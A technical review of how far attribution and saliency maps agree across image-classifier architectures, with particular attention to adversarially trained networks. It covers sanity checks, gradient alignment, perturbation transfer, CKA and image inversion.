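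Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, saw the same difference between signed and absolute maps in real networks. They took a trained Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and replaced its weights with random values one block at a time, from the output to the first layer. After each of the 17 steps, they compared the new map of a photograph with the original. If a method explains what a network has learned, its map should change greatly once the learning is gone. For input × gradient and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks. The Spearman correlation of the absolute values reflected this resemblance, but the correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

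They also kept an image fixed and multiplied it by random vectors in place of gradients. They concluded that the image dominates the product, especially when many of its pixels are zero. A handwritten MNIST digit is an extreme case. Its black background gets zero attribution from every network, so any two absolute maps will both have lower values in the background than on the digit.

A comparison with standard networks cancels this effect only if the photograph contributes equally to the maps from both kinds of network, which depends on how much the gradients vary from pixel to pixel. Suppose standard networks match the example above, and adversarial training halves the variance of the logarithms of the gradient magnitudes. The Pearson correlation of the sums becomes two thirds and the Spearman correlation of the maps rises from 0.48 to 0.65, although the gradients are still unrelated. If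 adversarial training instead doubled that variance, the Spearman correlation would fall to 0.32, which could hide a real increase in agreement. Santos and colleagues do not describe the spread of their gradients, so the direction of any error is unknown.

Their results for plain saliency maps avoid this problem, because those maps are not multiplied by the image. Agreement between architectures rose with adversarial training there too, so the shared factor can't be the whole explanation. For the methods that do multiply by the image, a researcher could measure the floor by multiplying a photograph by one network's gradient for that photograph, multiplying the same photograph by the other network's gradient for a different one, and correlating the two products. Any correlation that remains comes from the shared image, or from a layout that gradients have in common across all photographs.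 Doing this separately for robust and standard networks would show how much each correlation exceeds its own floor.

### Guided backpropagation and edges

Guided backpropagation does not explicitly multiply by the image, but it did worse in Adebayo and colleagues' test. Its maps and those of guided Grad-CAM hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and involves no training, produced strikingly similar pictures.

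They explained how edges can appear in a map without any learning by analysing a very small network. It slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, applies ReLU to each response and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel away from the border is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where ℓ is the network's output, *w* holds the filter's weights, and *a* is 1 wherever the filter's response is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit patch of sky, the filter responds in the same way at all nine positions around a pixel. All nine values of *a* are therefore equal, and the gradient is the same throughout the patch. At the edge of a roof, the filter may respond positively on one side and negatively on the other, so the gradient changes there. The edge becomes visible in the map even if the weights are random.

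This network is much simpler than a ResNet, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen when layers are stacked. In their tests on full networks, plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, which indicates that both methods respond to the weights. But all three of Santos and colleagues' architectures are convolutional, so a tendency to mark edges could make their maps somewhat similar before training.

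In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Guided backpropagation nevertheless gave positive importance to most of a handwritten digit, and input × gradient and integrated gradients still showed the digit's shape. Two networks could therefore have similar maps even if only one of them had learned to read digits.

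These findings make it hard to interpret a high correlation between two guided backpropagation maps. They also seem to conflict with Santos and colleagues' finding that agreement between architectures was higher after adversarial training. If guided backpropagation ignored the weights completely, training could not have changed the agreement, so the method must have kept some sensitivity to the weights in their networks. The increase in agreement is therefore better evidence than the level, which could come mostly from edges.

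*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of the randomisation tests depend on the images used. The study used pictures containing two items, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then passed modified versions of the tests, and the maps highlighted whichever item determined the label. One interpretation is that an ordinary photograph of one object gives every map the same obvious thing to highlight, so a map that depends on the network looks much like one that doesn't.

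The same problem affects comparisons between architectures. Santos and colleagues' data sets consist mainly of photographs of a single object. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the attribution maps of two robust networks may both highlight the dog because the rest of the picture is grass, even if one network uses the texture of the dog's fur and the other the outline of its head. Using photographs with several objects, or computing correlations only over the object's pixels, would make the test harder.

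### Smooth and coarse maps

Smoothing two maps can also raise their correlation. Suppose that each map is the sum of a pattern that both networks share and fine detail that is specific to one network. If the shared pattern has a variance of 1 and the detail a variance of 9, the Pearson correlation between the maps is

$$\frac{1}{1+9} = 0.1$$

Now suppose we replace each 3 by 3 block of pixels with its average. If the shared pattern changes slowly across the image, averaging barely affects it. If the detail is independent from pixel to pixel, it partly cancels out, and its variance falls from 9 to 1. The correlation then rises to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, though neither network has changed.

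Adversarial training may do something similar to the gradients themselves. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared standard and robust versions of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 on 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They added a large amount of random noise to each photograph and measured the Spearman correlation between the gradient maps before and after. The average correlation was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the standard ones. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average for the standard networks must have been about 0.03 or less, which means their maps of the noisy and clean photographs were almost unrelated. Gradient maps from two standard networks with different architectures would probably not agree much better.

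This offers a modest explanation of Santos and colleagues' main finding. Standard networks with different architectures might already share a broad pattern of sensitivity that fine detail hides, and adversarial training might mostly remove the detail. In the numerical example, training that reduces the variance of the detail from 9 to 1 has the same effect on the correlation as averaging over blocks. The robust networks would then agree more without having learned any new features in common.

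Such an increase would not be a measurement error, however, because the fine detail in a standard network's gradient is a real property of the function it computes. The gradient describes how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so two networks whose gradients differ in detail respond differently to those changes. But greater agreement between gradients may not mean that the networks rely on more similar parts of the object. One way to test this would be to smooth the maps of standard networks until they are as stable under noise as those of robust networks, and then correlate them across architectures. If the smoothed maps agreed as well as the robust networks' maps, the removal of detail would be enough to explain the difference.

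Bansal and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but compared a standard and a robust network of the same architecture. They measured the similarity between the robust ResNet-50's plain gradient and the standard ResNet-50's SmoothGrad map, which averages the network's gradients over many noisy copies of a photograph. Their measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small neighbourhoods. As they increased the number of noisy copies from 0 to 800, the similarity rose steadily to about 1.4 times its starting value. GoogLeNet showed the same trend. Guided backpropagation had a larger effect on the ResNet pair. Replacing the standard network's plain gradient with its guided backpropagation map raised the average similarity from 0.239 to 0.377.

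They regard these increases as misleading because the two networks are very different classifiers. The robust ResNet-50 was correct on 56% of ImageNet's validation images and the standard one on 76%, and only the robust one withstands small perturbations. This interpretation is convincing for guided backpropagation, which can produce edge-like pictures with random weights. It is less clearly right for SmoothGrad, because averaging over noisy copies of an image might reveal a broad sensitivity that the two networks share. The smoothed maps would then show what the networks have in common better than the raw gradients do. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, but it does show that the choice of method can raise the similarity of two fixed networks' maps by half. A correlation measured with one method is therefore a poor guide to the correlation another method would give.

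Integrated gradients also averages gradients over many images. When Bansal and colleagues compared a standard network's integrated gradients with a robust network's input × gradient, the similarity again rose as they averaged more runs.

Coarse maps are also more likely to correlate strongly by chance. Unrelated maps have an average correlation of zero at any resolution, but individual coefficients vary more when there are fewer values to rank. The standard deviation of the Spearman correlation between two unrelated rankings of *n* items is 1/√(*n* − 1), which is about 0.14 for the 49 regions of a typical Grad-CAM map and 0.004 for 50,176 independent pixels. A Grad-CAM correlation of 0.3 on one photograph can therefore be due to chance. Averaging over thousands of photographs removes this chance variation, but not the agreement caused by a shared bias, such as favouring the centre of the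 picture, where photographers tend to put the object. Correlating one network's map of a dog with another network's map of an unrelated truck would show how much agreement comes from such biases.

LIME, which does not use gradients, divides the photograph into patches of similar colour called superpixels, hides random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model to estimate how much each patch matters. Every pixel in a patch gets the same score, so the maps are coarse. If two networks' maps use the same patches, they share all their internal boundaries regardless of what the networks compute. Bansal and colleagues suspected that this inflated one of their measures, which compares the directions of edges in two maps and stayed high even when they changed LIME's random seed.

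### One architecture trained more than once

Even networks with the same architecture can produce different maps if they are trained separately. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) reports that the attributions of deep models change with seemingly unimportant random choices during training. The paper proposes ensembles that combine several models and decline to answer for some inputs. Across seven data sets, these ensembles gave consistent predictions when the random seed changed or a single training example was removed, and their attributions were also more consistent. Some of the disagreement between individual networks therefore comes from chance in training, and averaging can reduce it.

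Re Depaolini and Hasson measured agreement within and across architectures in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, the study of authenticity judgments mentioned earlier. They took six pretrained networks, froze their weights, and trained a small network on top of each to predict how authentic people find computer-generated images. They repeated this ten times per architecture, varying the random starting weights and the split of the 1,367 images into training and test sets, and then compared the ten maps of each test image in pairs.

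The table gives the average results. The overlap column shows the number of pixels in the highest-scoring 5% of both maps, divided by the number in the highest-scoring 5% of at least one.

| Architecture | Grad-CAM correlation | Grad-CAM overlap, top 5% | LIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ResNet152 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
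| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

One of the six networks was a ResNet trained with Barlow Twins, a method that needs no labels, by the researchers who developed it. The other five had learned from labelled images.

Even at a correlation of 0.99, maps differ somewhat in their most important pixels. An overlap of 0.77 means that two maps share about 87% of their top pixels, and DenseNet161's overlap of 0.41 means about 58%. People mostly look at the brightest areas of an attribution map, so the overlap may reflect what they see better than a correlation over the whole image.

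The high correlations in the table would probably be lower if each network had been trained from scratch. All ten versions of an architecture contained the same frozen network, so Grad-CAM built their maps from the same grids of activations and only the weights on those grids could differ. Like Santos and colleagues' study, this one therefore does not measure the most important baseline here, which is the agreement between two robust networks that differ only in their random seed.

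### Ordinary networks with different architectures

Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged each architecture's ten maps and correlated the averages between architectures. Averaging cancels much of the variation between training runs, so it should raise the correlation between architectures whose underlying maps are similar. The Grad-CAM correlations were still only low to moderate. Pixel masking, which hides small squares of the image and records how the predicted rating changes, gave correlations near zero for most pairs, and LIME gave low ones. Some of the disagreement between LIME maps may come from the method itself, because its simple linear models reproduced the networks' behaviour only moderately well.

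The two VGG networks' maps differed from those of the other four architectures but resembled each other. Their pixel-masking maps had a correlation of 0.35, the only clear exception to the near-zero values, and they were also the closest pair under LIME. Related architectures may therefore agree more than unrelated ones, which is another reason to give less weight to the agreement between ResNet-34 and PreActResNet-18 in Santos and colleagues' study than to agreement in pairs that include GoogLeNet.

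There is also evidence that the VGG networks used different information from the other four models. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a model could predict authenticity quite well by judging quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the part of each prediction that quality could explain, the VGG networks' correlation with authenticity was close to zero, while the other four models kept correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. At least part of the disagreement between maps therefore reflected a real difference between models, which attribution maps should show.

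These results probably underestimate how well ordinary image classifiers agree. The models predicted human ratings on a continuous scale, not classes. Most classifiers that are accurate will use the dog in a photograph labelled "dog", but a picture can look fake because of its lighting, its textures or a badly drawn hand, and different models can use different clues. The predictions were also only moderately accurate, correlating with people's ratings at 0.50 to 0.63. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that two networks will have similar maps because they do equally well at the same task.

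*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) supports this warning with a different kind of data. It compared models on 24 data sets, most of them tables of measurements or personal records rather than images. A hypothesis class is a family of functions that a type of model can represent, such as decision trees or linear formulas. The comparison included only cases where the models made the same prediction, so differences between the explanations can't be due to different predictions. The attribution method was SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features according to how much each one changes it, on average, when features are added in different orders.

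Pairs of tree-based models had an average Spearman correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree-based model and a linear one. In a further comparison, two neural networks averaged 0.55, only slightly more than the 0.51 for a neural network and a tree-based model. Thackshanaramana attributes the low correlation between neural networks to the random choices in their training. If the same holds for image classifiers, much of the disagreement between architectures could come from the random seed rather than from architecture itself.

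Thackshanaramana puts most weight on another experiment, in which the models were trained on identical data. Two models built with XGBoost, a tree-based program, had a correlation of exactly 1.00 despite different seeds, while XGBoost and a linear model had a correlation of 0.37. But with its default settings, which the study's main experiment used, XGBoost doesn't sample data or features at random, so changing the seed normally changes nothing. If this experiment used the same settings, the perfect correlation comes from comparing two identical models and doesn't show how much randomness in training would affect the correlation.

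The study also gives a mathematical argument that trees and linear models will keep disagreeing however much data they learn from. Some predictions depend on a combination of features, such as education and experience. A tree can represent the combination but a linear model cannot, so they must divide the credit differently. This argument does not apply to model families that can represent the same functions. Sufficiently large versions of ResNet and GoogLeNet probably come close to this, so the argument gives no reason to expect their maps to differ permanently.

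The largest comparison of ordinary image classifiers is more encouraging. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) computed LIME and SmoothGrad maps for 81 publicly available networks trained on ImageNet. The maps differed between networks even on photographs that the networks classified correctly, but combining all the maps of a photograph into one tended to pick out the main object. In a test with 85 networks and bird photographs in which people had marked the bird's pixels, the combined map matched the marked area better than any single network's map did. It seems that ordinary networks' maps tend to highlight the object but differ in which parts of it they miss and what else they include.

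Li and colleagues then scored each network by how closely its maps resembled the combined ones. With LIME, the scores of five well-known networks ran from 0.59 for AlexNet, an early design, through 0.73 for GoogLeNet, to 0.85 for DenseNet161. These are cosine similarities to a combined map, so they are higher than the similarities between two individual networks would be. If the combined map were a plain average of many maps scaled to equal length, a typical score would be the square root of the average similarity between pairs:

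$$\text{score} \approx \sqrt{\text{average pairwise similarity}}$$

A score of 0.8 would then correspond to a pairwise similarity of about 0.64. The conversion is rough, because Li and colleagues squared LIME's values before averaging them, and the shared superpixels may have raised all the scores. Neither the scores nor the converted values can be compared with Spearman correlations between saliency maps.

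More accurate networks tended to score higher on closeness to the combined map. Across the 81 ImageNet networks, the correlation between accuracy and this score was 0.81 with LIME and 0.78 with SmoothGrad. Having many similar networks in the group does not seem to explain the scores. When Li and colleagues rescored 16 ResNets in groups that contained only those ResNets and 10 to 20 random other networks, the new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones.

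This link with accuracy slightly strengthens Santos and colleagues' case. Their robust networks were usually less accurate on unmodified images than their standard ones, so if the trend among ordinary networks held, the robust networks' maps would agree less across architectures. Those maps agreed more, so higher accuracy cannot be the reason. However, Li and colleagues studied well-known, high-performing networks, and the trend they found may not extend to networks that lost accuracy through adversarial training.

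## Input gradients and shared sensitivity across architectures, including transformers

Santos and colleagues did not test vision transformers. Security researchers have tested several robust ones while studying transfer, which is when a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Transfer depends on the input gradients of the loss, which are closely related to saliency maps.

### Why transfer depends on gradients

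Suppose that networks *A* and *B* classify the same image *x*, and write *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub> for the input gradients of their losses. If a perturbation δ is small, the loss of *B* changes roughly in a straight line:

$$L_B(x+\delta) \approx L_B(x) + \delta\cdot g_B$$

The dot product adds up, over all pixels, the change in the pixel times the derivative there. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε that follows *A*'s gradient is δ = ε*g*<sub>A</sub>/‖*g*<sub>A</sub>‖. Substituting it gives

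$$L_B(x+\delta) - L_B(x) \approx \varepsilon\,\|g_B\|\,\cos(g_A, g_B)$$

If the perturbation had followed *B*'s own gradient, the cosine would be 1 and *B*'s loss would rise by ε‖*g*<sub>B</sub>‖, the largest possible increase. The cosine is therefore the fraction of this maximum that a perturbation made for *A* causes in *B*. For example, *B*'s loss rises by a fifth of the maximum when the cosine is 0.2 and hardly changes when it is 0.

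Under an L-infinity limit, only the signs of *A*'s gradient matter. The fraction is then the share of *B*'s total gradient magnitude at pixels where the two gradients have the same sign, minus the share where their signs differ. A fraction of 0.2 means the signs match at pixels that account for 60% of *B*'s total gradient magnitude.

Liu and others (2017) reported that different ImageNet networks with standard training had nearly orthogonal gradients. Demontis and others (2019) found that perturbations transfer better between models whose gradients point in similar directions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reported that perturbations made on robust classifiers transfer better than those made on standard ones. These findings don't establish that two robust networks have similar gradients, because a perturbation from a robust network might be more damaging to every network.

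### A robust transformer's gradients

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, directly measured how closely gradients align between networks. They wanted to protect photographs by altering them slightly before publication, and needed a network whose gradients resemble those of networks they could not access. On CIFAR-10, they compared five convolutional networks with XCiT-L12, a robust transformer.

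| Convolutional network | Training | Parameters (millions) | Mean gradient cosine with XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | Standard | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 36.5 | 0.012 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Robust | 36.5 | 0.209 |
| WideResNet-94-16 | Robust | 356.0 | 0.484 |
| PreActResNet-18 | Robust | 11.2 | 0.490 |

The two versions of WideResNet-28-10 have the same architecture, yet the robust one's cosine is about 17 times as high. PreActResNet-18, which Santos and colleagues also used, had a cosine of 0.49. By the formula above, a small perturbation along PreActResNet-18's gradient would increase the transformer's loss by about half the largest possible amount.

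These cosines are easier to interpret than correlations between saliency maps because they keep the gradients' signs. Sensitivity at the same edges raises the cosine only if the signs also tend to match. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the cosine of two random directions in that many dimensions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, far below the values for robust networks. Some of the agreement could still be generic, for example if fading an object into its background raises the loss of any robust network.

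The robust networks also came from several research groups with different training recipes. Santos and colleagues reported no pairs that differed in both recipe and architecture, so these cosines partly fill that gap. They show no sign of the weaker alignment in larger networks that Mądry and colleagues had found, since the largest and smallest robust networks are nearly tied. But three networks with different recipes can't rule out an effect of size.

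The comparison includes only one transformer, XCiT, and its small convolutions make it more like a ResNet than a plain vision transformer would be. The table compares the two standard networks only with a robust one, so it shows that standard and robust networks disagree, but not whether two standard networks disagree with each other.

### Sensitivity maps for four architectures

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study with the same lead author, addresses both gaps. It compared a standard and a robust version of each of four architectures on ImageNet-style photographs. ResNet-50 is a conventional convolutional network, and ConvNeXt-B is a newer one with some design choices taken from transformers. ViT-B is a plain vision transformer, and Swin-B is a transformer that exchanges information mostly within small windows of the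 image.

They reduced each gradient to an "adversarial sensitivity map". For each colour of each pixel, the map records +1 if the derivative is above 0.00001, −1 if it is below −0.00001, and 0 otherwise. They then computed the cosine similarity of the maps for 100 images that all the networks classified correctly.

The better argument against a plain cosine is that a few large values can dominate it. The gradients (10, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 10, 0) have a cosine of only 0.21, although both networks are sensitive to the same three values in the same direction. Their sensitivity maps are identical, so the similarity between the maps is 1. Wang and colleagues instead argue that a plain cosine treats all pixels as active contributors, although robust networks nearly ignore many of them. This is only partly convincing, because a derivative near zero adds almost nothing to a cosine.

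The similarity was near zero for pairs of standard networks and for pairs of one standard and one robust network. It was "consistently positive" for pairs of robust networks, including pairs of a transformer and a convolutional network. If two maps each mark *n* values as sensitive, their similarity is

$$\frac{\text{shared values with matching signs} - \text{shared values with opposite signs}}{n}$$

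For the similarity to be positive, the maps must therefore overlap somewhat in location and agree somewhat in sign. If each map marks 1,000 values, 400 of them shared, and the signs match at 300 of those 400, the similarity is (300 − 100)/1,000 = 0.2.

A weakness of the method is that it applies the same threshold to every network, whatever the overall size of the network's gradients. A very confident network has a small loss gradient, so only a few of its pixels may exceed the threshold, while most pixels exceed it in a less confident network. Marking the same percentage of pixels in every network would have removed this difference.

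### Perturbations that carry over between robust networks

Wang and colleagues also measured transfer directly, using PGD perturbations of at most 4/255 in the L-infinity norm on 500 images that every network had classified correctly. Each row of the table is for perturbations made against one robust network, and each column gives the percentage of the perturbed images that the robust network in its heading misclassified.

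| Perturbations made for | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| ViT-B | 7.4 | 1.6 | 42.0 | 5.4 |
| Swin-B | 7.0 | 2.2 | 13.6 | 32.4 |

Robust networks are hard to fool even with perturbations made for them, which makes the average of 5.8% for pairs of different architectures look low. Dividing each pair's percentage by the target network's own figure on the diagonal gives a fairer comparison. For example, ResNet-50's perturbations fooled ViT-B on 8.4% of images, while ViT-B's own perturbations fooled it on 42.0%, a ratio of 0.20. The twelve ratios range from 0.10 to 0.32 and average 0.18.

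This division could exaggerate the agreement. A robust network probably fails on the images it classified with the least confidence, and almost any disturbance might change its prediction on those. A comparison with the standard ResNet-50 largely answers this objection. Perturbations generated on that network had the same size limit but fooled the robust ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images, whereas those generated on the other three robust architectures fooled it on 6.8% to 7.4%. Matching the training therefore mattered much more here than matching the architecture.

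The comparison is not quite complete, because perturbations from standard networks look like noise, while those from robust networks tend to follow visible structure. A useful control would measure how often a perturbation with the same visible structure but random signs fools a robust network. If it fooled them on about 7% of images, the robust networks would share a weakness to structured changes in general rather than to the same specific changes.

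In the opposite direction, perturbations made for the robust ResNet-50 fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images, about the same as the average rate between robust networks. But the standard network's own perturbations fooled it every time, so dividing by that rate gives a ratio of 0.06, a third of the average ratio between robust networks. Without this division, a robust network could seem no more similar to other robust networks than to a standard one.

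In a larger study, *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found much higher rates of transfer. They made perturbations for four small networks and tested them on eight larger architectures, using standard and robust versions of every network. Both groups included a vision transformer. They trained the robust versions with "free" adversarial training, which reduces computation by updating the weights and the perturbation in the same pass through the network. Their perturbations followed integrated gradients instead of plain gradients, so their results are also relevant to one of Santos and colleagues' six attribution methods.

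Robust networks classified 13.2% of images correctly after perturbations made for other robust networks, compared with 48.1% after perturbations made for standard networks. Perturbations made for robust networks also did more damage than those made for standard networks when transferred from convolutional networks to transformers, or from transformers to convolutional networks. Awad and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives different models similar features and therefore a shared vulnerability.

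However, they allowed perturbations of up to 16/255, four times the limit in the table above. Wang and colleagues warn that changes this large can damage the content of the image, so that many networks fail without sharing any sensitivity. In their own results at 16/255, perturbations made for the robust Swin-B fooled the four standard networks on an average of 78.5% of images, even though the sensitivity maps of standard and robust networks have almost nothing in common. In Awad and colleagues' study, too, robust networks' perturbations did more harm to standard networks, reducing their accuracy to 26.6%, compared with 32.9% for standard networks' perturbations. At least part of the effect therefore occurs because robust networks produce perturbations that hurt every network. The results at 4/255 are better evidence of alignment.

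### The part that architecture plays

*Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2024) provides the clearest evidence of how much architecture shapes sensitivity without robust training. Hwang, Han and colleagues compared 69 standard ImageNet networks with accuracies between 79% and 83%, a range they chose so that differences in quality would not dominate. For each pair, they made perturbations of up to 8/255 for one network, tested them on the other, then reversed the roles.

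Their similarity score is the logarithm of the average percentage of images on which the perturbations fooled a network. Its maximum is log 100, about 4.6, for a network compared with itself. The average score across different architectures was 2.73, so the perturbations typically worked on about 15% of images (e<sup>2.73</sup> ≈ 15). For ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights, the score was 4.23, or about 69%. The corresponding percentage for ViT-S, a small vision transformer, was 67%.

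This is the repeated-training baseline that Santos and colleagues lacked, although it uses standard networks and measures transfer instead of comparing attribution maps. It suggests that the random seed matters much less than the choice of network. Thackshanaramana's comparison of neural networks, mostly on tabular data, had suggested the opposite.

The drop from 69% to 15% reflects differences in training as well as architecture, because the 69 networks varied in both. When Hwang and colleagues kept the architecture fixed but varied the training technique, such as image augmentation or the use of labels, the score corresponded to about 26% for ResNet-50 and 31% for ViT-S. Changing the training technique alone therefore accounts for most of the drop, and changing the architecture as well reduces the remaining transfer by roughly half. Adversarial training is itself a large change of technique,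 and they found that different adversarial training methods separated networks about as much as other techniques did.

They also fitted a model that predicts the similarity of two networks from 13 design features. The basic type, such as convolutional network or transformer, had the largest estimated effect, followed by the design of the first layer. Santos and colleagues' three architectures differ little in basic type.

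Grouping the 69 networks into ten clusters supports this. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 fell into the same cluster as ResNet-V2-50 and ResNet-V2-101, which order their operations as PreActResNet-18 does. The cluster also contained Xception, a later design derived from GoogLeNet's inception modules. Agreement between a ResNet and a robust transformer is therefore a harder test than any of Santos and colleagues' comparisons, and the positive results from XCiT, ViT-B and Swin-B strengthen their case.

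Robust networks probably still agree more when they have the same architecture. Wang and colleagues tested three robust versions of CLIP, a transformer image encoder, inside a system that answers questions about pictures. The versions had the same architecture but differed in their adversarial training. Perturbations made for one encoder were 43% to 91% as effective on a second encoder as perturbations made for the second encoder itself. For the four robust classifiers with different architectures, the range was 10% to 32%. The comparison is rough because the three encoders started from the same weights and did a different task from the classifiers.

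### From shared gradients to shared maps

Most of this evidence concerns gradients of the loss, while a saliency map usually shows the gradient of one class score. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) treats them as two separate maps and displays both for standard and robust versions of ResNet-50. With *S*<sub>k</sub> for the score of class *k* and *p*<sub>k</sub> for its probability, the gradient of the usual loss for an image of class *y* is

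$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} p_k\,\big(\nabla_x S_k - \nabla_x S_y\big)$$

The loss gradient thus depends on the other classes as well as the correct one. Two networks could have the same gradient for "dog", and so identical saliency maps for that class, but different loss gradients because one nearly classifies the picture as a cat and the other as a horse.

The difference disappears if the software computes the saliency map from the probability of the correct class instead of its score. The gradient of *p*<sub>y</sub> is −*p*<sub>y</sub> times the gradient of the loss, so the two maps rank the pixels identically.

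A bigger obstacle is that saliency maps discard the signs of the gradients, which transfer depends on. Suppose the gradient values of two networks follow a joint normal distribution across the pixels, with a correlation of 0.49, the highest value for a robust network and XCiT-L12. The Spearman correlation of their absolute values would be only about 0.16. Real gradients are larger in some regions than in others, and if those regions are the same for both networks, the correlation between their saliency maps would be higher. The gradient cosine alone therefore doesn't determine how similar the maps are.

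The same problem affects the standard networks. If two of them are sensitive to exactly the same pixels but with unrelated signs, their gradient cosine is near zero, yet their saliency maps still correlate perfectly. The near-zero cosines for standard networks therefore show that the networks respond differently to small pixel changes, but not that their saliency maps disagree. Bansal and colleagues found that such maps are unstable under noise, which is indirect evidence that they do disagree.

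Sensitivity maps also leave out the rank order of the pixels. Two robust networks may both be sensitive to a dog's head, with one responding most strongly at the eyes and the other at the outline of the ears. Their sensitivity maps could be identical, because every pixel above the threshold counts equally. The Spearman correlation of their saliency maps would be lower, and might be negative within the head. Santos and colleagues measured rank order directly, which none of the studies with transformers did.

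Robust networks that align on ordinary photographs may still classify unusual images differently. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for images that one robust network assigned to one class, such as "lion", and another assigned to a different class, such as "race car". They did this for all six pairs of ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L, which are close relatives of the four networks that Wang and colleagues compared.

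Reznik and colleagues found three images for every pair of networks and every ordered pair of eight classes, 1,008 in all. Because they selected the images for disagreement, the total doesn't indicate how often robust networks disagree in practice. The images do show that networks with partly aligned gradients can draw their boundaries between classes in different places.

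## Internal representations and predictions of robust networks

Researchers have compared robust networks by their activations and predicted classes, as well as by their input gradients. The modified universality hypothesis came from the work on activations. On ImageNet, robust networks with different architectures have more similar representations than standard networks do, but their predictions agree less often. These findings don't establish whether their attribution maps agree, because a map depends on more than the activations.

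### Comparing activations with CKA

Researchers can't compare two networks' representations of an image entry by entry, because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary and the number of neurons may differ. For example, the last layer before the classifier has 512 neurons in a ResNet-18 and 2,048 in a ResNet-50. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids both problems by measuring how activations vary together over many images. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) used CKA to compare layers of different architectures.

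The calculation starts by passing the same *N* images through both networks. The activations fill two matrices, *R* and *R*′, with one row per image and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, the score is

$$\text{CKA}(R,R') = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top}R\rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top}R\rVert_F\,\lVert R'^{\top}R'\rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of *R*′<sup>⊤</sup>*R* is proportional to the covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other, so the numerator is large when many neurons in the two networks vary together. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't change if the neurons are reordered or if a representation is rotated or multiplied by a constant.

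*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) illustrates a flaw in CKA with two networks of one neuron each. One neuron fires when a picture contains a cat's ears and the other when it contains a cat's tail. If ten of 20 photographs show cats, with the ears visible in all ten and the tail in nine, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.90. Their CKA, which for single neurons is the square of the correlation, is 0.82, although they respond to different parts of the animal. A saliency map for the first network would highlight the ears, and one for the second would highlight the tail.

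The high score comes from the photographs, since cats nearly always have both ears and tails. Wings and cockpits also go together, as do tables and chairs. Any similarity measure based on correlated activations will be high for two networks that rely on different features, if those features usually appear together.

### Inverted images

Image inversion separates such features by building pictures that contain mainly what one network uses:

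1. Pick a target image, such as a cat, and a seed image from a different class, such as a toucan.
2. Record the network's activations for the target in the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier.
3. Measure the distance between those activations and the seed's, and compute its derivative with respect to every pixel of the seed.
4. Change the seed slightly in the direction that reduces the distance, then repeat the third and fourth steps. Jones's published code does this 2,000 times.

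With φ for the activations, *s* for the image being changed and *t* for the target, the procedure minimises

$$\frac{\lVert \varphi(s)-\varphi(t)\rVert_2}{\lVert \varphi(t)\rVert_2}$$

Many different images would give nearly the same activations as the target. Because the search starts at the toucan image and moves in small steps, it tends to find one that keeps the parts of the toucan image that the network ignores. Inverting through the tail network gives a toucan with a cat's tail but no cat's ears, because adding ears would not bring the activations closer to the target's. When the ear network receives this picture, its neuron stays at zero, and over a large set of such pictures the correlation disappears.

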